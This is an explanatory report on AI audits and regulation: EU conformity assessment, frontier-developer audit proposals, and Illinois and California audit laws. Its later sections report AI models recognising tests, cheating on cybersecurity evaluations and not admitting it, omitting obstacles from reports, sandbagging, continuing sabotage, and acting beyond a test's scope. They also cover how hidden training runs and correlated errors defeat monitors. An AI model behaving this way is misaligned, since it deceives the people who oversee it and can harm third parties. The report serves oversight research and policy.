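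For most high-risk uses the maker does this assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the AI system's technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and normally registers it in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documentation, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the system goes on sale.

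Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to certify products. Notified bodies are often private companies, and the maker usually chooses and pays one. The rules differ by type of system:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, education and most other listed uses | The maker | December 2, 2027 |
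| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The maker may do it if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

The 2026 amendments fixed these dates, so companies can't count on another delay if the technical standards are late again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system put on the market before the rules apply is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment, and would have a reason to put off major improvements.

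The amendments also made some of the work easier. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies with fewer than 750 employees can use simpler documentation and proportionate assessment procedures if they are below certain financial limits. Makers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, an employer may be unable to tell whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently.

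### Should makers assess their own systems?

The maker knows the system best and can test it throughout its development, whereas an outside assessor has to learn how it works. Software also changes often, and waiting for a new certificate could delay a correction. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, so the Act limits their role, at least at first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments have only postponed the problem. Requiring an outside certificate for every hiring tool would add to those demands.

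Self-assessment can still deter cheating if authorities check enough systems after they go on sale. Large companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company could save €300,000 by skipping its tests and would be fined €15 million if caught, the chance of detection would need to exceed 2% for the expected fine to outweigh the savings. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, in which case authorities would have to catch a much larger share of the companies that cheat.

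Deterrence does less to prevent honest mistakes. A team that never thought to test its hiring tool on older applicants probably won't notice the omission when reviewing its own documentation. The maker also gains from a favourable finding, so self-assessment lacks both kinds of independence. In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to make outside assessment the general rule for high-risk systems. Boeing's record with the 737 MAX supports their concern about self-assessment.

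Outside assessors can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women before regulators stopped it in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Its inspectors announced their visits, which gave employees time to hide the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. Medical device rules passed the same year require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

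A cheaper safeguard for hiring tools would be to let makers assess their own tools and have national authorities repeat the tests on a random sample of them. Repeating a test is easier for software than for a company's accounts, because an authority can run the same thousand applications through the tool and compare the results with the maker's. The authority would need staff who understand the tests, and either the maker's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

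## Audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models

A hiring tool does one task, so an authority can test it by running job applications through it. General-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can write software, give medical advice and look for security flaws in other people's computers, and nobody has a complete list of what they can do. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, do most of the safety testing themselves and decide which outsiders may examine a model, for how long and on what terms.

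*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors routinely examine these companies, much as accountants examine listed companies. The auditors would verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These authors would gain from a bigger market for audits, but they are also among the few people who have tried to do this work.

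### Why audit the whole company

The proposal covers four kinds of harm: misuse of a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack; model behavior that nobody intended; theft or sabotage of the model or customers' data; and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They compared their list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The incidents it didn't cover either involved other technology, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm.

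An auditor can test a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Suppose she correctly reports that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The developer may also have a more capable model that only its staff use and that refuses nothing. It may connect the chatbot to a new tool next week, after which her result no longer applies. A user may split an attack into harmless-looking steps and request them in separate chats. Or a thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor has treated a part as the whole. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, when key engineers knew only the original, weaker version of MCAS, a flight-control system.

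To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of hardware use can reveal a model that the company never mentioned. If a developer can't account for a tenth of its computing power, it may be hiding something or just keeping poor records, and an auditor would want to know either way. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules, for example whether the safety team has ever managed to delay a release.

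### What auditors need to see

At the end of 2025, most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, like any customer. Such testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe. An auditor who wants to know the worst a model could do needs a version without safeguards, since a criminal might find a way around them. Depending on how sure she has to be, she may also need the model's weights, training records, meeting minutes and past incident reports.

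Developers have good reasons to keep much of this secret. A rival could copy their methods, and a hostile government could use stolen weights for cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show comparable secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and the developer could show each of them only part of the material.

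Software can also let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, and can hide the test questions from the developer so that the developer can't train the model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

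### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much an audit can establish. The costs are the paper's own very rough estimates:

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What could still escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The answers of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
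| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
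| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her. After three weeks, she might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she also repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers get. She can catch a company that is careless or publishes only its best results, but probably not one that sets out to deceive her. From AAL-3 upwards, auditors look for deception as well as error.

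When Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately feasible. One of the first audits at that level, in their view, was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of 2026 if auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets, and they recommended it for the companies closest to the state of the art. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

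An AAL-4 audit would have to convince someone who believes the company will cheat whenever it can. The paper borrows this standard from arms control, because the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. The auditors would have to rule out selective disclosure, secret copies of models without safeguards, and even fairly small hidden training runs.

The more chips a company has, the harder it is for auditors to rule out a hidden training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several state laws, would occupy all of them for about 29 days, or 8% of a year. Auditors who could account for 95% of the chips' time would notice the gap. If the company had a million chips, the same run would take up only 0.8% of their time over the year and could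 fit within the 5% that the auditors couldn't account for.

AAL-4 auditors would want evidence from the chips themselves of what the chips had computed, and would take some apart to check for tampering. Employees who reported computing power that had not been accounted for could earn a bounty. Several audit teams would work separately, sharing no tools or suppliers, to guard against both shared errors and bribery.

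### What Illinois and California require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts the companies to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

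Illinois went further with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a similar framework. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it has complied. According to Mondaq, no other state requires an annual audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

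California's two newer laws, both signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. AB 1405 requires people who audit compliance with state AI rules to register. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks.

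On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed this up. The criteria for the credential, originally due by January 2028, must now be ready by May 1, 2027, and the state is to start registering auditors by December 1, 2027. Unregistered auditors' work becomes unlawful in January 2029, according to Mondaq. Newsom also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026 on whether to require auditors inside developers' laboratories, outside verification of developers' safety reports, and a "kill switch" to disable a model. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

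The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027. A federal law could replace the Illinois audits, because the state act lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead. That standard must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's, so a law that only required companies to publish their plans would not qualify. Congress could also override the state laws, and the Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

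### The new laws beside the Gujarat experiment

The bill's terms could still change, so this comparison includes only the enacted laws and the rules that worked in Gujarat:

| | Illinois | California | Gujarat's new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | A lottery |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the findings | The company, with the same limit for credentialed auditors | A central pool |
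| Who checks the auditor | Nobody has the task of repeating the work | A state agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings |
| What access the auditor has | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Whatever the company agrees to | Visits to the plant to take measurements |
| Who sees the results | The public, in a summary and a redacted report | SB 813 makes auditors report their methods to the state, but not what they found at each company | The regulator |

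Illinois guarantees auditors more access than outside testers have usually had, and its redacted reports will let outsiders compare different auditors' work. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies did in Gujarat when auditors reported false readings. Banning fees that depend on the findings does little to solve this problem, because the auditor will still want to be rehired the next year.

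The state may not see much more than the public does. The attorney general can ask for the audit report, but the developer may first remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies. Such a ban protects secrets but makes it hard for anyone to repeat the audit. If one audit had to satisfy both states, the ban could also conflict with AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years. A sealed archive on the developer's premises might solve both problems, provided the developer couldn't alter it.

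Illinois could adopt parts of the Gujarat design fairly easily. The state will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, and legislators could extend these fees to pay for the audits. The state could then choose the auditors, although a lottery would work poorly because there are so few of them and some have worked for the companies they would audit. For a backcheck, a second team could repeat some of the tests on a stored copy of the same model with the same settings.

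Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. A college could repeat an auditor's chimney measurement within a couple of weeks, but nobody can quickly check whether an auditor was right that a catastrophe was unlikely. The state could instead test audit teams on models with planted faults and hire those that find the most.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB check the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. California's agency comes closest to this, but SB 813 doesn't require it to inspect any audits. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the company pay the auditor. At AAL-2 they accept weaker protections, such as waiting periods before staff move between companies and auditors, and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client.

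### Which models the threshold leaves out

The Illinois act covers a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California uses the same figure, and New York adds that the computing must have cost more than $100 million. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with a very large model but little revenue would therefore not have to hire an auditor.

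The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. In Illinois, a large developer that trains even one model above the threshold has to hire an auditor, but most of the duties the auditor checks don't apply to the developer's models below the threshold.

Suppose a developer trains model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and, a year later, a more capable model B with 6 × 10²⁵. The developer's framework must cover A, and the developer must publish a summary of A's risks and report to the state on the risks of using A inside the company. None of these duties applies to B. If A deceives the developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must tell the state within 72 hours, but the law only encourages it to report the same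 behavior by B.

B could lose its exemption, because the act counts later training as well as the original run. If the developer uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to improve B, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the duties apply. But the definition doesn't mention computing used for other models, so if B was trained partly on A's answers, the operations used to train A probably don't count towards B's total.

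A company whose models all fall below the threshold isn't a frontier developer under the act, so it needs no auditor to check its arithmetic. Outsiders would struggle to check it too, because they can see little of how these models are built, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Each company first judges for itself whether the act applies to it, as with New York City's hiring law. An auditor could confirm a low figure only with a nearly complete record of how the company used its hardware, which the proposal expects only at AAL-3.

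Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by ability. A general-purpose model counts if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition follows risk more closely but is harder to apply. Before training starts, a company can estimate how many computing operations it will use, but it can't be sure how capable the model will be. Whether the model counts also depends on what rival companies release.

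A simpler change would be to keep the threshold for choosing which companies to audit and have the auditor examine every general-purpose model those companies train. Audits would then cover model B, but they would still miss a company that had built a model as capable as B without ever training one as large as model A.

### What audits cost and what skipping one costs

A company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.1% of it on a $600,000 AAL-1 audit, or 1% on a $5 million audit. Either sum would be negligible for the largest developers, though staff time and any delay to a release could cost them more. Brundage and colleagues add that if only the careful companies pay for audits, they put themselves at a disadvantage, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

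The penalties in Illinois are small by the same measure. A developer that skipped its first audit would pay at most $1 million, roughly the price of an audit at AAL-2. The missing report would at least be obvious. A developer that breaks its own framework to release a model early is more worrying. If an extra month of sales is worth $50 million, a $3 million penalty won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. It would need another reason to comply, such as the risk of lawsuits or of losing customers who read the audit report.

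### Too few auditors and too few clients

Illinois requires auditors to have either technical expertise in the safety of frontier models or experience employing or contracting with experts who do. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. California treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its rules on independence and reporting. Accountants know how to sample records and document their findings, but few have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

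Many of the people who have tested the most capable AI models learned to do so at the companies they would audit. California's 12-month rule reduces the risk that an auditor will protect decisions she took part in. But an honest auditor who learned to test models the way the developer does may still share her former colleagues' assumptions and overlook the same dangers.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead auditor bring in subcontractors, for example for computer security or biology, and accrediting auditors in tiers. They hope that insurers and government buyers will create demand by requiring audits. Fast growth could lead to poor audits. Even in accounting, a much older profession, PCAOB inspectors find deficient audits far more often at small US firms than at the Big Four.

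The small number of frontier AI developers is also a problem, because an auditor that works only for them would depend heavily on each one. Enron was a small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole, but it mattered a great deal to one of the firm's offices. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its income from each. Auditors can spread their income only if they also work for other kinds of customer. Payment from a central pool would help more, because a developer that disliked a report couldn't move its money to another auditor.

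### What a clean report would mean

In Illinois the auditor must judge whether the developer has followed the act, including its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and protects its weights, but the act doesn't say how safe a model has to be. A developer can therefore comply more easily by promising less. If the auditor only confirms that the company has a procedure and keeps records of using it, the audit will be close to what Michael Power called "the control of control".

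Tests of the models themselves would tell readers more, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that measure what the assessor wants to know are notoriously hard to build. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. A company can usually correct faults before the report comes out, so most published reports will probably be favourable, as most opinions on company accounts are. The public may take a favourable report to mean that a model is safe, when it may mean only that the auditor found no glaring fault in three weeks of work.

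California's law, SB 813, could make this worse. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the law makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but not decisive. This gives companies a reason to commission audits, but also to choose the cheapest one that a court will recognise. Judges could reduce the second incentive by asking what the auditor was allowed to see and what she found.

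To address the criticism that audits give false assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state the level of assurance and its limits, and that findings expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year and review each major release or accident when it happened, while software would monitor the product continuously for changes. A yearly Illinois report could be out of date within weeks if the developer released a new model or removed a safety filter. Even a current finding may be wrong if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than it would with a customer.

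## What changes when the actor being checked is an AI model

A food inspector can order lunch before she shows her badge, and the cook will treat her like any other customer. An auditor testing an AI model finds it harder to pose as an ordinary user, because the test may look artificial. The model may detect invented data, a tool that gives inconsistent answers, or an obstacle that seems deliberately placed. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation awareness". It undermines the condition that those under review can't predict which cases the checker will examine.

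### Tests that the model recognises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. In one alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

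The 96% comes from one test of one model, and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Still, a rate that high limits what an auditor can conclude. Suppose she runs 1,000 tests and the model misbehaves in none of them. If every run is good evidence of how the model treats customers, she can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. If she counts only the 40 runs in which the model didn't raise the possibility of a test, she can say only that the rate is below about 7%. Even those 40 runs are doubtful evidence, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

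Evaluation awareness distorts a result only if it changes what the model does, and it doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings it encounters while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

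The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

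Other models have behaved better when they knew about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it tentative. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites stronger evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation.

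An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. She would need to know how it affects each model in each test, and developers don't always publish this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for an earlier model. But the company said little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

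### What a test result is still worth

Some test results remain informative even when a model recognises that it is being tested. If it completes a dangerous task, it is able to do that task. Misbehaviour in a test is also evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that often justified attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

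Good test results are weaker evidence when the actor is an AI model. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities may lack them or may be holding back, a possibility Anthropic raises in its own risk report, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that behaves well may do so only in tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Scores can still help to compare models. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models that did better in its test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though the test understated how well they all behaved.

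More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs that models suspected a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. When researchers simulated ordinary use, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. OpenAI warns that a simulation that fools one generation of models may not fool the next. But a test need not remove every source of suspicion. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, it will probably do so in real use too, so the result is still representative.

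Auditors can check many decisions after the fact, without staging a test. For example, they can draw a random sample of the decisions a hiring tool has already made about real applicants, as the inspector general did with insurers' denials. The model then has no artificial test to recognise. This works for software that makes thousands of similar decisions a month, but it is much less useful for detecting the disasters that worry auditors of frontier developers, since a sample of ordinary work will probably contain none.

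### When AI models make the same mistakes

Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another, since people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. How many errors this catches depends on how often both models fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the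 questions that both got wrong.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form the measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

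Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so the similarity is 9/18, or 0.5.

Either model would then be a poor check on the other. Out of 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong, and they share 55 of those errors, compared with 10 if their errors were unrelated. A person who looks into every disagreement will therefore find 45 of the first model's 100 errors instead of 90. Letting the second model overrule the first wouldn't help whether or not the errors were related, because the two are equally accurate and the second would change as many right answers to wrong ones as it corrected.

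AI checkers also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had got more of the questions right in their multiple-choice version (51%, against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong if it would have got the question wrong itself.

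Both papers studied models that are now about two years old, and mostly used multiple-choice questions. Newer models may differ, but the trend in both papers gives little reason to expect more varied mistakes. An office that wants an AI checker should use cases with known answers to measure how often the checker shares the first model's errors, rather than assume that choosing a different brand is enough to avoid them. People can share a model's errors too, but they can also check facts directly, for example by telephoning an employer or examining a patient. A proof checker such as Lean, where one can be used, doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

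The other kind of independence, having no stake in the finding, is also uncertain. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3-Codex, helped debug the software that their developers used to evaluate them. It is reasonable to want someone else to do that work even without suspecting either model of sabotage, just as a company's finance director shouldn't write the auditor's test plan.

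### One model, many employers

Someone who fails to get an interview usually applies elsewhere, and the next employer judges the application independently. If both employers use the same model to screen applicants, the second decision may only repeat the first.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, all of them would refuse only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰). When each employer instead used a model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the employers used one model that always gave the same ranking, they would interview the same quarter and refuse the other 75%.

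Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so being rejected by every employer is not always an injustice. The simulation also left out that an employer whose favourite candidate goes elsewhere will make another offer. When Kim and colleagues added this, with one vacancy per employer, a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who got offers had more of them and could choose the job they liked best. People with little time to apply were also at less of a disadvantage, because applying to 30 employers instead of one made a match only about twice as likely under a shared model, compared with about seven times as likely when employers' choices were random. Employers did worse under a shared model because the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired.

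Shared screening is most concerning when the model is wrong about a particular person, for example because it misreads an unusual career. She may then lose every interview, rather than only some of them as she would if employers used different models. New York City's bias audits can't reveal this because they compare groups and don't follow one person across employers. A regulator could look for it by running the same few hundred applications through the tools of several large employers. A shared model does make the remedy simpler, because a single correction applies everywhere the model is used.

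### Whom a penalty deters

An employee who thinks about padding an expense claim has money and a job to lose. An AI model has neither, so the law penalises the company that built or used it. The company can estimate how likely a penalty is and, if it expects to lose money, fix the model or stop using it.

Deterrence is easier in one respect when a single model makes all the decisions. Suppose 100 caseworkers decide 1,000 claims each and an inspector reads 300 files at random. She sees about three files per caseworker, too few to judge any of them well. If one model decides all 100,000 claims, she has 300 files from the same decision-maker. A fault that affects 1% of the model's decisions will appear in at least one of those files about 95% of the time. The company can't expect to hide a common fault for long if inspectors competently examine even a small share of the model's decisions, although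 they would probably miss a fault that affects one claim in 100,000.

Within an AI company, training serves some of the purposes that punishment serves among people. Developers score a model's conduct and adjust the model to make high-scoring conduct more likely. Successful training would remove the tendency to cheat, whereas a clerk who fears an inspection may still want to. But training can only reward what the scoring measures, so if the scorer mistakes a shortcut for a good solution, training will encourage the shortcut. OpenAI tracks signs of misconduct during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it.

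A model can recognise that an action is against the rules and still take it. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and that all five cheated. Some reasoned about whether an action counted as cheating and then took it anyway. More capable models did not cheat more, and AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers had trained them.

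Evaluation awareness could in theory deter bad behavior at work if a model behaved better whenever it suspected a test and could never rule one out. Current models seem to distinguish tests from real work too well for this. In OpenAI's comparison, they mentioned a possible test in 57% to 84% of the test cases but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones, according to Infobae. Those models also behaved worse in the test, so more suspicion would not necessarily have improved their work.

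### Updates after the audit

An auditor can expect a careful caseworker to be much the same two months later, but an AI model can change overnight, sometimes without changing its name. In spring 2026, AISI retested Anthropic's Mythos Preview about a month after its launch. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. Anyone who relied on the first test would have underestimated the newer version's capabilities.

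Testers may also receive a different model from the one customers get. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's description of the early version it examined, which was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Testing that version would have overstated the released model's ability.

An update can improve some kinds of conduct and worsen others. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Successive versions also do not follow a steady trend. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, and found that Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

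Evaluators may disagree about why a newer model scores better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

A yearly audit is poorly suited to an AI product that changes often. If a vendor updates its hiring tool every month and the auditor comes each January, she examines one version in twelve. Her report should name the exact version and settings she tested, and the vendor should repeat at least part of the audit after each update. Retesting the tool costs far less than retesting a hundred caseworkers, and the vendor can keep the old version and run it alongside the new one.

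### Running the same case again

When an employee does something alarming, it can be hard to tell whether it was out of character. With an AI model, investigators can recreate the situation many times and count how often the model does the same thing. In AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Some of these actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

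A tester who stopped after five runs would have had roughly a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access for the test, so the count doesn't show how often customers would encounter such behaviour.

Reruns are just as useful for ordinary decisions. If a benefit office submits one claim to its model 100 times and gets 70 approvals and 30 refusals, the claimant's result depends partly on chance, and a person should probably decide the case. The Board of Veterans' Appeals refused even to study how consistently its judges decide. A judge may remember a file from an earlier reading, but earlier runs don't affect a model that keeps no record of them.

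### A paired test of a hiring tool

An auditor can also change one fact about an applicant and leave everything else as it was. In this invented example, she takes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. She submits every copy separately to a hiring tool that either invites or rejects the applicant:

| Copy with a man's name | Copy with a woman's name | Number of applications |
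|---|---|---|
| Invited | Invited | 270 |
| Invited | Rejected | 50 |
| Rejected | Invited | 20 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 660 |

The tool invites 320 of the men and 290 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.91, which would look reassuring in a New York bias audit. But the qualifications in each pair are identical, so the useful evidence is in the 70 applications where the name changed the result. The tool invited only the man in 50 of these and only the woman in 20. Random variation in the tool's output would favor each about equally, and would produce a split this uneven about once in 2,000 such tests. The auditor can conclude that the tool treats the names differently, and that the women receive 30 fewer invitations per 1,000 applications as a result.

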